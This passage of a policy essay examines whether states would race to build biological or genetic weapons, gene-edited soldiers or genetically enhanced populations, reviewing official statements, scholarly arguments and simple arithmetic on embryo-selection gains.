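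Cross and Carus argue that a new biological arms race is very unlikely, mainly because governments have found biological weapons to be of little military use. France, Britain and the United States all abandoned them and relied on nuclear weapons. Past arms races involved weapons such as battleships and missiles, which rivals could see and count. Biological programmes are secret, and large ones tend to rely on factories that can start production in wartime rather than on big stockpiles, so a government can't tell whether it is ahead or behind. The programmes also bring no prestige, because a country can't boast of one without admitting to a crime.

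Cross and Carus also point to how governments have responded to accusations. For about a decade, Russia has claimed that the United States and others run secret biological weapons programmes, including in Ukraine. If mutual fear were enough to start a race, some country should have responded with its own programme, but Cross and Carus know of none that did. This test is useful but imperfect, since most governments not close to Russia did not believe the claims.

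A more serious problem is that Cross and Carus's own account of intelligence casts doubt on the programme counts they rely on. They say that intelligence agencies largely cannot detect small covert programmes, and that American analysts badly underestimated the Soviet programme. Today's count may be low partly because some programmes are still undiscovered, whereas historians have had fifty years to find those of the 1970s. The evidence that few governments have used biological weapons is stronger, because a large attack would be hard to miss.

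They may also be too quick to play down the international taboo. They think governments avoid biological weapons mainly because the weapons are useless, and that the taboo follows from this. But the prospect of diplomatic credit was one of Nixon's several reasons for giving them up. It is hard to say how useful governments would have judged the weapons to be if using them had carried no stigma.

### Whether new biology and AI change the calculation

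The opposing view is that biology has changed since these programmes failed. Scientists can now read, write and edit genes cheaply, and AI systems can help design biological molecules and guide laboratory work. If that makes biological weapons easier to build and more effective, governments that once saw no point in them might reconsider, and their rivals might follow.

Cross and Carus call this technological determinism, the belief that a technology spreads because it is possible, whatever people want or can organise. They cite the scholar Kathleen Vogel, who says it assumes that developments, "once set in motion, are unstoppable". Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both think that tacit knowledge and the way laboratories work are large obstacles to making biological weapons. Cross and Carus add that the life sciences have advanced enormously in recent decades, but the number of state programmes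 has not risen to match.

Other researchers think this underrates AI. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that people have exaggerated the protection that tacit knowledge provides. That October, Cross and Carus called AI's effect on less skilled attackers "untested and unproven", but there was already some evidence to the contrary. In April, researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere had published a test of practical problem-solving in virology laboratories, on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Within a few months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models have improved a great deal since then. People still have to test a weapon in the physical world, as researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study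 of Existential Risk have pointed out, and AI advice only partly removes that obstacle.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Most of the worry about AI concerns individuals and small groups, who have lacked the skill to make biological weapons. The American government had that skill but closed its working programme. Nixon's officials wanted to know what the weapons were for, and cheaper or easier production would not by itself have answered that question.

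The argument for matching a rival's weapons program would become stronger if advances in biology made the weapons more useful to a government, for example by making their effects predictable or letting an attacker protect its own people first. Some writers and officials have even imagined weapons that would harm only one ethnic group.

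## Genetic weapons and gene-edited soldiers

Since 2016, officials in the United States, Russia and China have warned that someone might use genetics for military purposes. Some warned of weapons, usually germs, that would harm one ethnic group and spare others, and others of soldiers with altered genes. None of them showed that a rival had either, and there is no public sign that any government started its own programme in response. That is only moderately reassuring, because the Soviet Union hid a very large biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

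### The American threat assessment of 2016

Every year the US director of national intelligence gives Congress a list of threats to the country. In February 2016 the director, James Clapper, included a paragraph on genome editing, which means changing an organism's DNA at chosen places. A technique called CRISPR had recently made this much cheaper and easier. Clapper put the paragraph under the heading of weapons of mass destruction, after the entries on North Korea's bombs and Syria's chemical weapons.

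The hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017), shows that the paragraph itself was cautious. Clapper wrote that research in countries with "different regulatory or ethical standards" from Western ones probably increased the risk that someone would create harmful biological agents or products. He did not accuse any country of working on a weapon, and he expected technical limits to keep hindering researchers. He also left genome editing out of his spoken summary to the senators of the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist Yelena Biberman and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno therefore overstate the assessment in The Hastings Center's *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race* when they write that it described genome editing as a potential "weapon of mass destruction".

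American intelligence agencies listed genome editing again in 2017 and 2022, according to *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (Gronlund, 2018). The government's known response was defensive. In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a $65 million programme on ways to control, block and reverse gene edits. The Pentagon also paid for a 2018 study by the National Academies, which gave little weight to the idea that an enemy might spread a harmful inherited trait through a human population, since that would take generations.

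### Putin on engineered soldiers

On 21 October 2017, President Vladimir Putin told a youth festival in Sochi that scientists were close to being able to design people, such as a brilliant musician or a soldier who could fight "without fear, compassion, regret or pain". He said this "might be worse than a nuclear bomb", as quoted in International Business Times' *Putin Predicts Superhuman Soldiers Will Be Worse Than Nuclear Bombs* (2017).

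Putin cited no intelligence and accused nobody. People at the festival were already discussing the subject. HSE University reports that 42 per cent of one student panel agreed that "personal modification" would be the main economic sector of the future, and that a student presented the panel's results at a session with Putin. Putin wanted world leaders to agree on rules before such soldiers existed, which is nearly the opposite of saying that Russia must build them first.

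Putin had sounded different in 2012, when he was running for president. In a newspaper article he predicted weapons based on new principles, including genetic ones, that would be as effective as nuclear weapons but "more 'acceptable'" politically. Biberman (2021) points out in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* that a construction boom followed at more than two dozen institutes that had belonged to the Soviet biological and chemical weapons establishment. But the buildings could serve many purposes, and the article also predicted beam, geophysical and "psychophysical" weapons, so together they are weak evidence of a plan for any one of these weapons.

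### Chinese military writing on ethnic attack

The Chinese evidence is mostly books and articles by officers and military scientists. Kania and VornDick (2019) give the fullest account in *China's Military Biotech Frontier*. An apparently authoritative strategy textbook from China's National Defense University mentions "specific ethnic genetic attacks". Zhang Shibo, a general who used to run that university, wrote in a 2017 book that biotechnology could produce more dangerous germs. Kania and VornDick find it troubling that the same themes recur at several influential institutions. But they warn against reading these works as official doctrine, and note that other Chinese military experts have called the idea of ethnic genetic targeting mistaken.

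The 2020 edition of the textbook, which Biberman and Moreno quote, lists ethnic attacks alongside bioterrorism, large epidemics and tampering with food. The list can be read as dangers to China at least as easily as things China might do. Many foreign readers also depend on the English version in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series. The institute, part of the US Air Force, used an automated translation engine and tells readers to expect errors.

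Kania and VornDick found that Chinese authors were also studying foreign efforts, including DARPA's biology office, a Russian "zombie gun" and a supposed Israeli project to attack Arabs with genetic weapons. The Israeli story goes back to a 1998 British newspaper report that nobody has substantiated. So some of the Chinese writing that worries Americans draws on rumours about other countries. American officials now cite Chinese thinking in their own warnings. In its first review of its biological defences, published in August 2023, the Pentagon said that China saw biology as a "new domain of war", according to The Washington Times (2023).

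Mauroni and Cross (2025) argue in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* that new biotechnology and China's approach to war have transformed the threat, and that the Pentagon may be preparing for the wrong kind of attack. Glenn Cross also thinks, with Carus, that a biological arms race is very unlikely. These positions are compatible because a country can improve its defences against new weapons without building them itself. In *Chinese Military Thinking at the Crossroads of Biological Security*, Dale-Huang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) expect the Chinese armed forces to emphasise both biotechnology and health diplomacy. They propose that the American and Chinese militaries talk more about global health.

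### Ratcliffe's charge about Chinese soldiers

In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence and later head of the CIA, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that China had "conducted human testing" on its troops to develop "soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities", and that Beijing recognised no ethical limits in its pursuit of power. This was the most specific accusation any senior official had made. Ratcliffe attributed it to American intelligence but published none of the evidence. China called his article a "miscellany of lies".

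Ratcliffe didn't say he meant gene editing, though many people took him to mean it. Biological enhancement could mean a stimulant, and many armies, including the American one, routinely test stimulants on soldiers. Snopes (2021), in *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?*, found no evidence that China was genetically enhancing its soldiers. It asked the intelligence director's office whether the new Biden administration stood by Ratcliffe's claim, but had received no answer when it published.

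A year later, in December 2021, the American Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, alleging that they used biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not mention gene-edited soldiers. But in April 2025 a commission set up by Congress to study biotechnology warned that today's military technology would "seem quaint" once China fielded genetically enhanced troops, according to Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* (2025). The commission's chairman, Senator Todd Young, gave Axios more modest examples of what he wanted for American forces, such as making long-lasting blood near the battlefield and producing more powerful propellants.

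### American-funded laboratories and genetic data

Nine days after his speech in Sochi, Putin said that someone was collecting biological material from Russians all over the country. The US Air Force had in fact advertised for tissue samples from Russians. It explained that it was studying muscle and joint injuries and needed samples to match a Russian set it already had. Global Voices' *In Offhand Remark, Putin Says Someone Is Harvesting Russians' Biological Material* (2017) describes the jokes that followed online and how arthritis research led to speculation about genetic weapons.

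A year later Putin turned to Georgia, where the United States had paid for a public health laboratory near Tbilisi. He said that people were developing substances that could affect a person selectively "based on their ethnicity", but added the qualifier "if they are being conducted", according to JAMnews' *Vladimir Putin on biological weapons in Georgia and the afterlife of Russians* (2018). Georgia responded by inviting foreign experts to visit the laboratory, but Russia declined to take part. Twenty-two experts from 17 countries toured it in November 2018 and saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful work.

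In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia made similar accusations about laboratories there, including a claim that researchers were looking for agents that would harm Slavs. The United States said that its money had gone towards securing dangerous germs and detecting outbreaks. Russia then became the first country to take a formal complaint to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. In November the Council voted on a Russian proposal to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

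As with the KGB's briefings in the 1970s, it is hard to know how many Russian officials believe these claims. The claims were useful to a government that needed reasons for a war. They could also provide cover for the offensive programme that the United States says Russia has, but no one has shown that they caused that programme.

China's warnings have focused on genetic data. In 2023 its Ministry of State Security, which runs much of the country's espionage and counter-espionage, told the public that foreigners could use such data to make weapons that target people of a particular race. The ministry did not identify any such weapon. China had already tightened limits on what foreign organisations can do with Chinese genetic samples, through 2019 rules and a biosecurity law that took effect in 2021.

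The United States has moved in the same direction. In 2019 the Defense Department advised troops not to use mail-order DNA tests, citing unspecified "unintended security consequences". In February 2024 President Joe Biden ordered restrictions on selling Americans' genetic and other sensitive data in bulk to countries such as China. Here the two governments have matched each other, but in restricting access to data. These measures make it harder to collaborate on medical research, but they don't threaten anyone.

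### Why most geneticists doubt ethnic weapons

A weapon aimed at an ethnic group would need to target a genetic variant that nearly all members of the group have and nearly everyone else lacks. Such variants are very rare. In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared variation in blood proteins among people around the world. He found that about 85 per cent of the variation was between individuals within the same population, and only about 6 per cent was between the groups conventionally called races. Later studies of DNA have found broadly the same pattern.

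Populations differ in how common many gene variants are. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in the target country have a certain variant, as do 20 per cent of people in the attacking country. A weapon that depended on this variant would miss 40 per cent of its intended victims and strike 20 per cent of the attacker's own people. The problem is worse because ethnic groups are social categories whose members migrate and intermarry, so they don't match national borders. More than five million Americans have Chinese ancestry, and both Russia and China contain dozens of ethnic groups.

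Ancestry tests work, which is a common objection, but a weapon would have to solve a far harder problem. The tests use a computer to combine thousands of slight differences in the frequency of genetic variants, each of which is weak evidence alone, and they only have to produce a report. A weapon would have to make the same distinction reliably inside a living body, and a germ would have to keep making it while it spread and evolved.

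Someone may still try to develop a genetic weapon. Scientists from apartheid South Africa's secret programme told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that they had worked on ways of harming black people selectively, without success. Specialists haven't dismissed the possibility either. *Scientific Risk Assessment of Genetic Weapon Systems* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, resulted from a year-long project on whether someone could misuse precision medicine, which tailors treatment to patients' genes, to target people by their genes. It calls the possibility "long-speculated but incompletely understood".

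### Biberman's case for taking genetic warfare seriously

Biberman thinks governments should plan for genetic warfare, though she accepts that human populations have far more genetic similarities than differences and that ethnicity is not a biological category. She argues that armies have avoided biological weapons because such weapons were hard to make, hard to deliver and impossible to aim. She expects advances in synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and other fields to remove all three obstacles. The resulting weapons could be as destructive as nuclear ones and nearly as easy to obtain as the tools for a cyberattack.

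Biberman also tries to predict who would admit to having genetic weapons. A government could keep such a weapon secret to surprise an enemy, or reveal it to deter an attack. She expects states with nuclear weapons to hide a genetic weapon because they already have a deterrent. States and groups without nuclear weapons would have more reason to announce one. She thinks most attackers would act secretly, except those who wanted to spread terror or take credit for genocide.

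She defines a genetic weapon as any genetically engineered biological weapon, so much of her case would hold even if ethnic targeting proved impossible. Her case is weakest on the technology, where she relies on forecasts, some of which she calls speculative. She answers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that living material is unpredictable mainly by expecting science to overcome the problem. She predicts that states will openly claim a genetic deterrent, but none has yet, perhaps because that would mean admitting to a banned programme.

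Biberman proposes more openness by governments, closer work between officials and biologists, international norms and better protection of people's genetic data. She does not recommend that the United States build genetic weapons. If she is right that such weapons would be cheap and easy to hide, a matching arsenal would be a poor response, because a government can't retaliate against an attacker it can't identify.

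### Editing soldiers

An army could change its soldiers' genes in two ways. Somatic editing changes genes in a living person's body cells, and that person's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations inherit the change. An army that chose heritable editing would have to wait about eighteen years for the first edited children to reach enlistment age, and they might then refuse to enlist or be poor soldiers.

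Somatic editing is quicker, and doctors already use it on sick people. In the first approved CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease and a related disorder, doctors remove blood-forming cells, edit them, destroy the patient's remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. The treatment costs about $2.2 million in the United States and requires weeks in hospital. That can be well worth it for someone with a terrible illness, but it would be hard to justify for a healthy young soldier who might become only somewhat fitter.

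Gene editing will presumably become safer, but most useful traits, such as endurance or calm under fire, depend on many genes as well as on upbringing and training. A single gene can also affect several parts of the body. Snopes quotes Christophe Galichet, a researcher at the Francis Crick Institute in London, warning that an edit might give someone bigger muscles but later cause cancer.

Armies have easier ways to get most of what they want from gene editing, so editing would be worth its risks only if it could do something these cannot. A stimulant keeps a pilot alert for one night and then wears off. Night-vision goggles work at once, and one soldier can pass them to another. Training improves judgement and teamwork, which nobody knows how to improve by gene editing.

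### The French opinion

France has considered this question in more detail than most countries. In January 2020 its armed forces ministry asked the new Defence Ethics Committee, made up of 18 soldiers and civilians, for advice, and published it that December as *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier*. The committee looked about ten years ahead and considered only what crosses "the body barrier", such as drugs, vaccines and implants. It left out training, weapons and exoskeletons that need no surgery.

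The committee accepted part of the matching argument. It wrote that France must not hold back research on augmentation, because its forces might fall behind those of other countries, including allies. But it said the armed forces should never use an augmentation that weakens a soldier's control over the use of force, interferes with free will in firing, or makes it impossible to return to civilian life. It also ruled out augmentations whose side effects nobody has studied, and the use of "eugenic or genetic practices" to augment soldiers. The last ban makes no exception for somatic editing, and the committee could imagine no circumstances that would justify breaking it.

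For everything else, the committee asked commanders to compare each augmentation with the alternatives and to prefer reversible augmentations. For instance, it asked whether eye surgery or a drug for night vision would be any better than binoculars. According to an appendix, French forces already had substances against fatigue, stress and pain, but none of the implants it listed. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, 37 per cent of French pilots did without even slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night.

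Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, summed up the policy as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation. But she also said that "not everyone has the same scruples as us" and that France would regularly reassess its position, according to CNN (2020). Her caution is compatible with the ban, because France can abstain without much risk if a rival's edited soldiers would be only slightly better than well-equipped French ones. A large, proven advantage would weaken the case for abstaining, and the regular reassessments allow France to change its policy if one appears.

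### What the United States, Britain and China say they are doing

The United States has worked openly on improving its soldiers for decades. By 2003, a director of DARPA was stressing the importance of "human enhancement", according to IRSEM, a French defence research institute. Its best-known recent effort was a powered suit of armour, which President Barack Obama jokingly called Iron Man in 2014 and special operations commanders abandoned in 2019. The declared American work closest to gene editing is a DARPA programme, announced in 2018, to protect people against disease, chemicals and radiation by temporarily adjusting how active their genes are. DARPA stressed that this would not change their DNA.

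Britain has announced no programme to edit soldiers either, but its defence ministry has come closest to arguing that countries must match their rivals. *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), a discussion paper it wrote with the German armed forces' planning office, says that adversaries will not observe the same ethical limits and are already developing augmentation. It says that countries might have to do likewise or lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. The paper covers many kinds of augmentation, from sleep and nutrition to brain implants and gene editing. The argument is much weaker for gene editing than for the others, because nobody has shown that an edited soldier would fight better.

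Chinese military researchers have shown more interest in genes. Kania and VornDick cite a 2016 doctoral dissertation that named CRISPR as one of three main technologies for enhancing troops and urged China to "seize the initiative". They found military institutions involved in five of at least fourteen Chinese trials of CRISPR. The trials were mostly for cancer, and military hospitals in China treat civilians too. In 2019 Kania and VornDick thought that editing soldiers for combat was still only hypothetical.

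In 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported the most striking Chinese result since then. Researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences had put a gene from the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions, into human embryonic stem cells and found that the cells withstood radiation much better. They suggested that the work might one day help produce soldiers who could survive nuclear fallout. They had tested only cells in a dish, and they published the result in a journal that scientists in other countries could read. If such a treatment ever worked in people, a rival could probably start copying it long before China had treated an army.

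## Genetic enhancement of a whole population

A government could also try to make its whole population healthier or cleverer, and expect its economy, its science and eventually its armed forces to benefit. Metzl, who had served on the staff of the US National Security Council, gave the fullest version of the argument that governments must match their rivals in genetics. His *Brave New World War* appeared in 2008, four years before scientists first reported editing genes with CRISPR.

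Metzl asked what other countries would do if one of them had soldiers who needed only an hour of sleep a night. He was not worried about battalions that could run at 100 miles an hour. The full effects of genetic enhancement might take 30 years to appear, but he doubted that rivals would wait that long. He wrote that once one country started, "others will immediately set out to keep pace".

He then imagined that China had developed people who were more innovative and could work longer hours. The United States and Europe could do nothing and perhaps decline, start enhancing their own people, or try to halt the Chinese programme. He found it easy to believe that some states would use force. Poorer countries might relax their rules on genetics to avoid falling further behind.

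The nuclear arms race, Metzl's main evidence that others would follow at once, is a poor guide because most countries that could have built a bomb did not. He knew this, since he praised the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its record and proposed a Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty modelled on it. Countries that knew more about genetics would share basic science with the others, and all members would write common rules into their own laws. He suggested banning human cloning and allowing only those changes to embryos that the resulting person could not pass on. Countries that stayed out could lose research grants from members, and their students might find it harder to enter genetics programmes abroad. Members that allowed systematic violations might face economic sanctions. A committee of experts and ethicists would report on each country every year, and members would regularly renegotiate the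 list of abuses.

The rule about inheritance would protect later generations but do little to prevent a race, because a gifted engineer is just as useful to a state if her children do not inherit the gift. To prevent a race, members would have to agree on which enhancements to forbid, which Metzl thought would be much harder.

### The 2008 hearing

Metzl's article impressed Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who chaired a congressional subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. Sherman held a hearing on the subject on 19 June 2008. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs published the transcript as *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008).

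Sherman compared genetics with the atomic bomb, which arrived six years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. But he expected genetics to bring medical benefits long before it caused problems, so its introduction would be "gradual, not explosive". He meant that governments had time to negotiate and should not waste it. His remark also weakens the case for matching a rival's program, since a country would have time to copy an advantage that emerged gradually.

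Metzl told the subcommittee that it was too early to draft a treaty because nobody could yet make a "designer baby". He now said that a country that objected to enhancement could do nothing, join in, coerce the others, or help build some form of global governance. He thought the last option was imperfect but very likely the best.

Richard Hayes ran the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that favoured strict controls. He thought countries already agreed on a good deal. Of the 30 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 83 per cent had banned heritable genetic modification and 77 per cent had banned genetic screening for non-medical purposes. No worldwide treaty required these bans. Most countries outside the OECD had no policy, which Hayes called an open invitation to rogue scientists.

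The best example of actual competition given at the hearing came from Metzl, who said that some people in Singapore wanted its rules on embryo experiments to be at least as permissive as Britain's so that it could keep attracting scientists. This was real pressure on a government, but it was pressure to attract research rather than to produce enhanced citizens.

Sherman also worried about cheating. He complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country legally come within months of building a bomb, and he wanted a genetics treaty that would keep countries well short of what it banned. Metzl replied that such a treaty could restrict only the uses of the science, because the same research would also help to eliminate diseases. Sherman said he was "a little scared of that".

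Paul Billings, a geneticist who ran a cancer-testing company, was less alarmed. He thought a foreign country's new gun was probably a bigger threat to American lives than genetic engineering, and that drugs and robotics would give the armed forces what they wanted sooner. Sherman still closed the hearing with the usual argument for matching rivals, "if we do not do it, they will". He thought this would remain true until the world had a comprehensive treaty with effective enforcement.

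### A country that opts out

In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, a 2019 excerpt from his book *Hacking Darwin*, Metzl imagines leading a country that has banned genetic enhancement. The ban covers both embryo editing and embryo selection, in which doctors test several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant the one with the preferred genes.

In Metzl's story, the country would also have to keep enhanced people out. Officials would test the genes of everyone who arrived, but they could rarely recognise an altered genome without a record of the original. They would give pregnancy tests to women of fertile age and perhaps question those who were pregnant with a polygraph. Metzl concludes that enforcing the ban this way would require a police state.

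The leader can accept that the country will gradually fall behind, and hope that enhancement turns out badly elsewhere. That may become too hard as talented people emigrate, parents hear about foreign children who do better on IQ tests, and the generals complain. The leader can then give in, and a referendum ends the ban. Otherwise the leader can try to stop everyone else, first by persuasion, then through an alliance or a treaty, and finally with sanctions or military force. Metzl thinks a war is conceivable, since countries have invaded one another for much weaker reasons. His main example of a target is a weak Central Asian country that sells enhancement to foreign parents, and he leaves open whether the United States would fight China over the same thing.

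Most of this police state follows from assuming that a country that bans enhancement must also exclude enhanced people. Britain, Germany and France ban embryo selection for traits that depend on many genes, according to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), but they do not test travellers. A government afraid of falling behind would have good reason to welcome clever immigrants, whether or not they were enhanced. It would need border tests only if it also wanted to keep its population's genes unaltered, which is a different aim from keeping up with rivals.

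Metzl does not advise the United States to start enhancing people to stay ahead. He later served on a World Health Organization committee on genome editing. In a recent post on his website, he opposes both unrestricted genetic engineering and a permanent ban on it.

### Greely's reply

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, answered Metzl's original article with *The Genetics of Fear*, published in the same journal, *Democracy*. He thought Metzl had exaggerated what genetic engineering could do.

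To engineer a trait, scientists must be able to insert genes safely, know which genes to insert, and know what else those genes do. They had engineered traits in plants, fruit flies and rodents, but sacrificed thousands for each success. Gene therapy, the easier task of changing genes in people already born, had produced almost no successes in nearly 30 years. Scientists knew the genes behind about 4,000 rare diseases, but Greely expected many ordinary traits to depend on 40 or 50 genes, each with a small effect. Scientists could not look for genes for super-vision, because no living person has it.

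He also warned that combining several "high intelligence" variants might produce "geniuses who always contract fatal childhood cancers", and that scientists could find out only by trying the combination on children. He said genetically engineered super-intelligence would remain fiction for at least the next several decades. If scientists did overcome these obstacles, he expected the world to have plenty of warning.

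Greely then asked what difference genetic engineering would make if it worked. Aeroplanes and binoculars already let soldiers fly faster than falcons and see better than eagles. A government that wanted a stronger army would do better to spend its money on weapons.

Greely also thought Metzl's treaty was unworkable. Making bomb material takes reactors or thousands of centrifuges, and countries have hidden even those. Human genetic engineering would need at most a small laboratory and an IVF clinic, which are cheap and common, so a government that thought enhancement was vital to its security could easily cheat. Few governments would leave such decisions to a panel of experts and ethicists, and supervising thousands of laboratories would delay treatments for the sick. Greely preferred to leave safety to national regulators, restrict coercion, and make any enhancement that worked available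 to everyone who wanted it.

On its own, Greely's point about cheating would support the matching argument, because it implies that nobody could verify a rival's promise. But he thought a cheater would gain very little, so he could concede the point without accepting the argument. Herbert York reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

The comparison with machines is more convincing for soldiers than for a whole population. A soldier can use binoculars instead of having sharper eyes, but people still have to design the binoculars, and Metzl's imaginary China was trying to produce more people capable of such work. Greely's answer to that threat depends almost entirely on his claims about genetics.

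### What has changed since 2008

Greely's remark about gene therapy is out of date, since regulators have approved treatments for several diseases. His guess of 40 or 50 genes was also far too low. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor of height that uses about 12,000 places in the genome. A common variant at one of these places typically changes height by a millimetre or less.

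This complexity has hindered prediction less than Greely implied. Geneticists compare the DNA of very large numbers of people, estimate the tiny effect associated with each variant, and add these effects to get a polygenic score. A clinic can then rank embryos by their scores without knowing how any of the variants work.

Editing is harder, because scientists have to change the variant that causes the effect, not a harmless one nearby that is usually inherited with it. Visscher and colleagues say that very few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty. They calculated that if the best-known variants were all causal, ten edits per disease might cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent. The risk of major depression would fall only from 15 per cent to 9 per cent.

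The paper did not model intelligence, but it reports that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a variant of that size would shift IQ by less than about 0.15 points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take at least a hundred favourable changes, all correctly identified.

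Nobody can genetically enhance a whole population today. Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it may be technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants, but they call its practicality highly uncertain. Their estimate is close to Greely's "several decades". Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells the main alternative, embryo testing.

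Greely's warning about side effects also still holds, since a variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Editing tools are improving, but choosing which changes to make remains a separate problem. Metzl reports that Dieter Egli and colleagues recently made targeted changes in human embryos without the major chromosomal damage that earlier methods often caused.

### How much embryo selection could add

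Greely wrote about genetic engineering and said little about embryo selection, which companies in the United States now sell. Most of them emphasise health. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that its customers typically gain one to four years of healthy life. It also reports that the company's calculator, tried on a set of twenty embryos, gave 1.66 years for the healthiest. Some companies also offer scores for intelligence.

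A short formula gives the average gain in IQ from choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one:

gain = i × 15 × √(v/2)

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score captures. The formula halves v because the genetic variance between siblings is half that in the population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. The factor i is how far the best embryo is above the average one, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred.

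Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points if scientists knew all the relevant variants. This matches the formula with v at one half. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at about 9 points, because the variants that standard tests measure capture only about a third of the variation. He expected about 3 points with the best score available in 2016. The table applies the formula to these cases and to a score that captures a tenth of the variation.

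| What the score captures | v | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant variants | 0.50 | 11.5 points | 19 points |
| Everything standard tests could measure | 0.33 | 9 points | 15 points |
| A tenth of the variation (illustration) | 0.10 | 5 points | 8 points |
| Best score of 2016 | about 0.035 | 3 points | 5 points |

Visscher and colleagues cite a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. This is consistent with the formula for a score that captures about an eighth of the variation. A single round of IVF often produces fewer than ten usable embryos, and not all of them lead to a birth, so real gains would be lower than those in the table. Siblings already differ by about 12 points on average, so parents could hardly tell whether selection had produced a gain of 3 or 5 points.

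Researchers also disagree about v. Parents who carry favourable variants may also give their children a better home, so a score based on the whole population partly measures the home. Choosing between a couple's embryos does not change the home. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on two groups of siblings and attributed most of its predictive power to the genes themselves. That is good evidence for embryo selection, but the score underlies a commercial product, according to a statement published with the journal's *Editor's Note*, so an independent test would be worth having.

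Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much larger changes if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then breed from the best embryos, select among the results and repeat, fitting many generations into a few years. *New Paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this iterated embryo selection. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs and sperm made from ordinary cells, but no one has produced a child this way.

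### The average and the exceptional

To illustrate how much this would matter to a rival country, suppose that from now on 1 per cent of one country's births gain 15 IQ points. Both figures are high. Clinics cannot deliver that large a gain today, and the technique requires IVF, which accounts for only 2 or 3 per cent of American births.

Thirty years later, the enhanced people of working age are between 22 and 29. If people work from 22 to 64, the programme has reached 8 of the 43 year-groups in the workforce. The average IQ of the workforce has risen by

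(8/43) × 0.01 × 15 ≈ 0.03 points.

No economist could detect an effect that small. Visscher and colleagues make the same point about cholesterol. If 1 per cent of people had edits that lowered their cholesterol by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

The effect on the number of exceptional people is much larger. Normally about 1.35 people in every thousand have an IQ above 145, three standard deviations above the average. Enhanced people start 15 points higher, so they need to be only two standard deviations above their own average to pass 145, and about 22.75 in a thousand do. In a year-group where 1 per cent are enhanced, the rate is

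0.99 × 1.35 + 0.01 × 22.75 ≈ 1.56 per thousand,

which is 16 per cent more than before. Above 160 the increase is about 42 per cent.

The stronger case for a race concerns top researchers. A small number of people probably make a large share of important discoveries, so a government competing in science may care more about its best few thousand researchers than about the average worker. It could increase their number without persuading most parents to use IVF, and the increase would be greater if the parents who took part were unusually able.

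The 16 per cent rise assumes that each enhanced child gains 15 IQ points. If the gain were 9 points, the share of people above 145 would rise by about 5 per cent, and if it were 3 points, by less than 1 per cent. A high IQ also doesn't make someone a great scientist. Even a 15-point gain would add only about 770 people above 145 a year in a country with 3.6 million annual births, roughly the American number. A country could recruit that many gifted adults from abroad without waiting for children to grow up. China already has about twice as many births as the United States, which affects the supply of talent far more than a 16 per cent rise would.

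A country would also lose little by waiting. If it copied a rival's programme after eight years, when the first enhanced children were old enough for fairly reliable IQ tests, it would never be more than eight year-groups behind. At worst, its workforce would average 0.03 IQ points lower than its rival's and have about 3 per cent fewer people with IQs above 145. The loss could be greater if the rival's scientists used their head start to make a breakthrough that others could not copy.

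Large gains from editing would come much later. If scientists could edit hundreds of variants by 2055, the first edited children would start work in about 2077, and people born before the change would still be working until almost 2120. Iterated embryo selection might arrive sooner and produce much larger gains, but those children would also take two decades to grow up. By then, machines may be doing much of the research that a government wanted cleverer people to do.

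### Whether countries would compete

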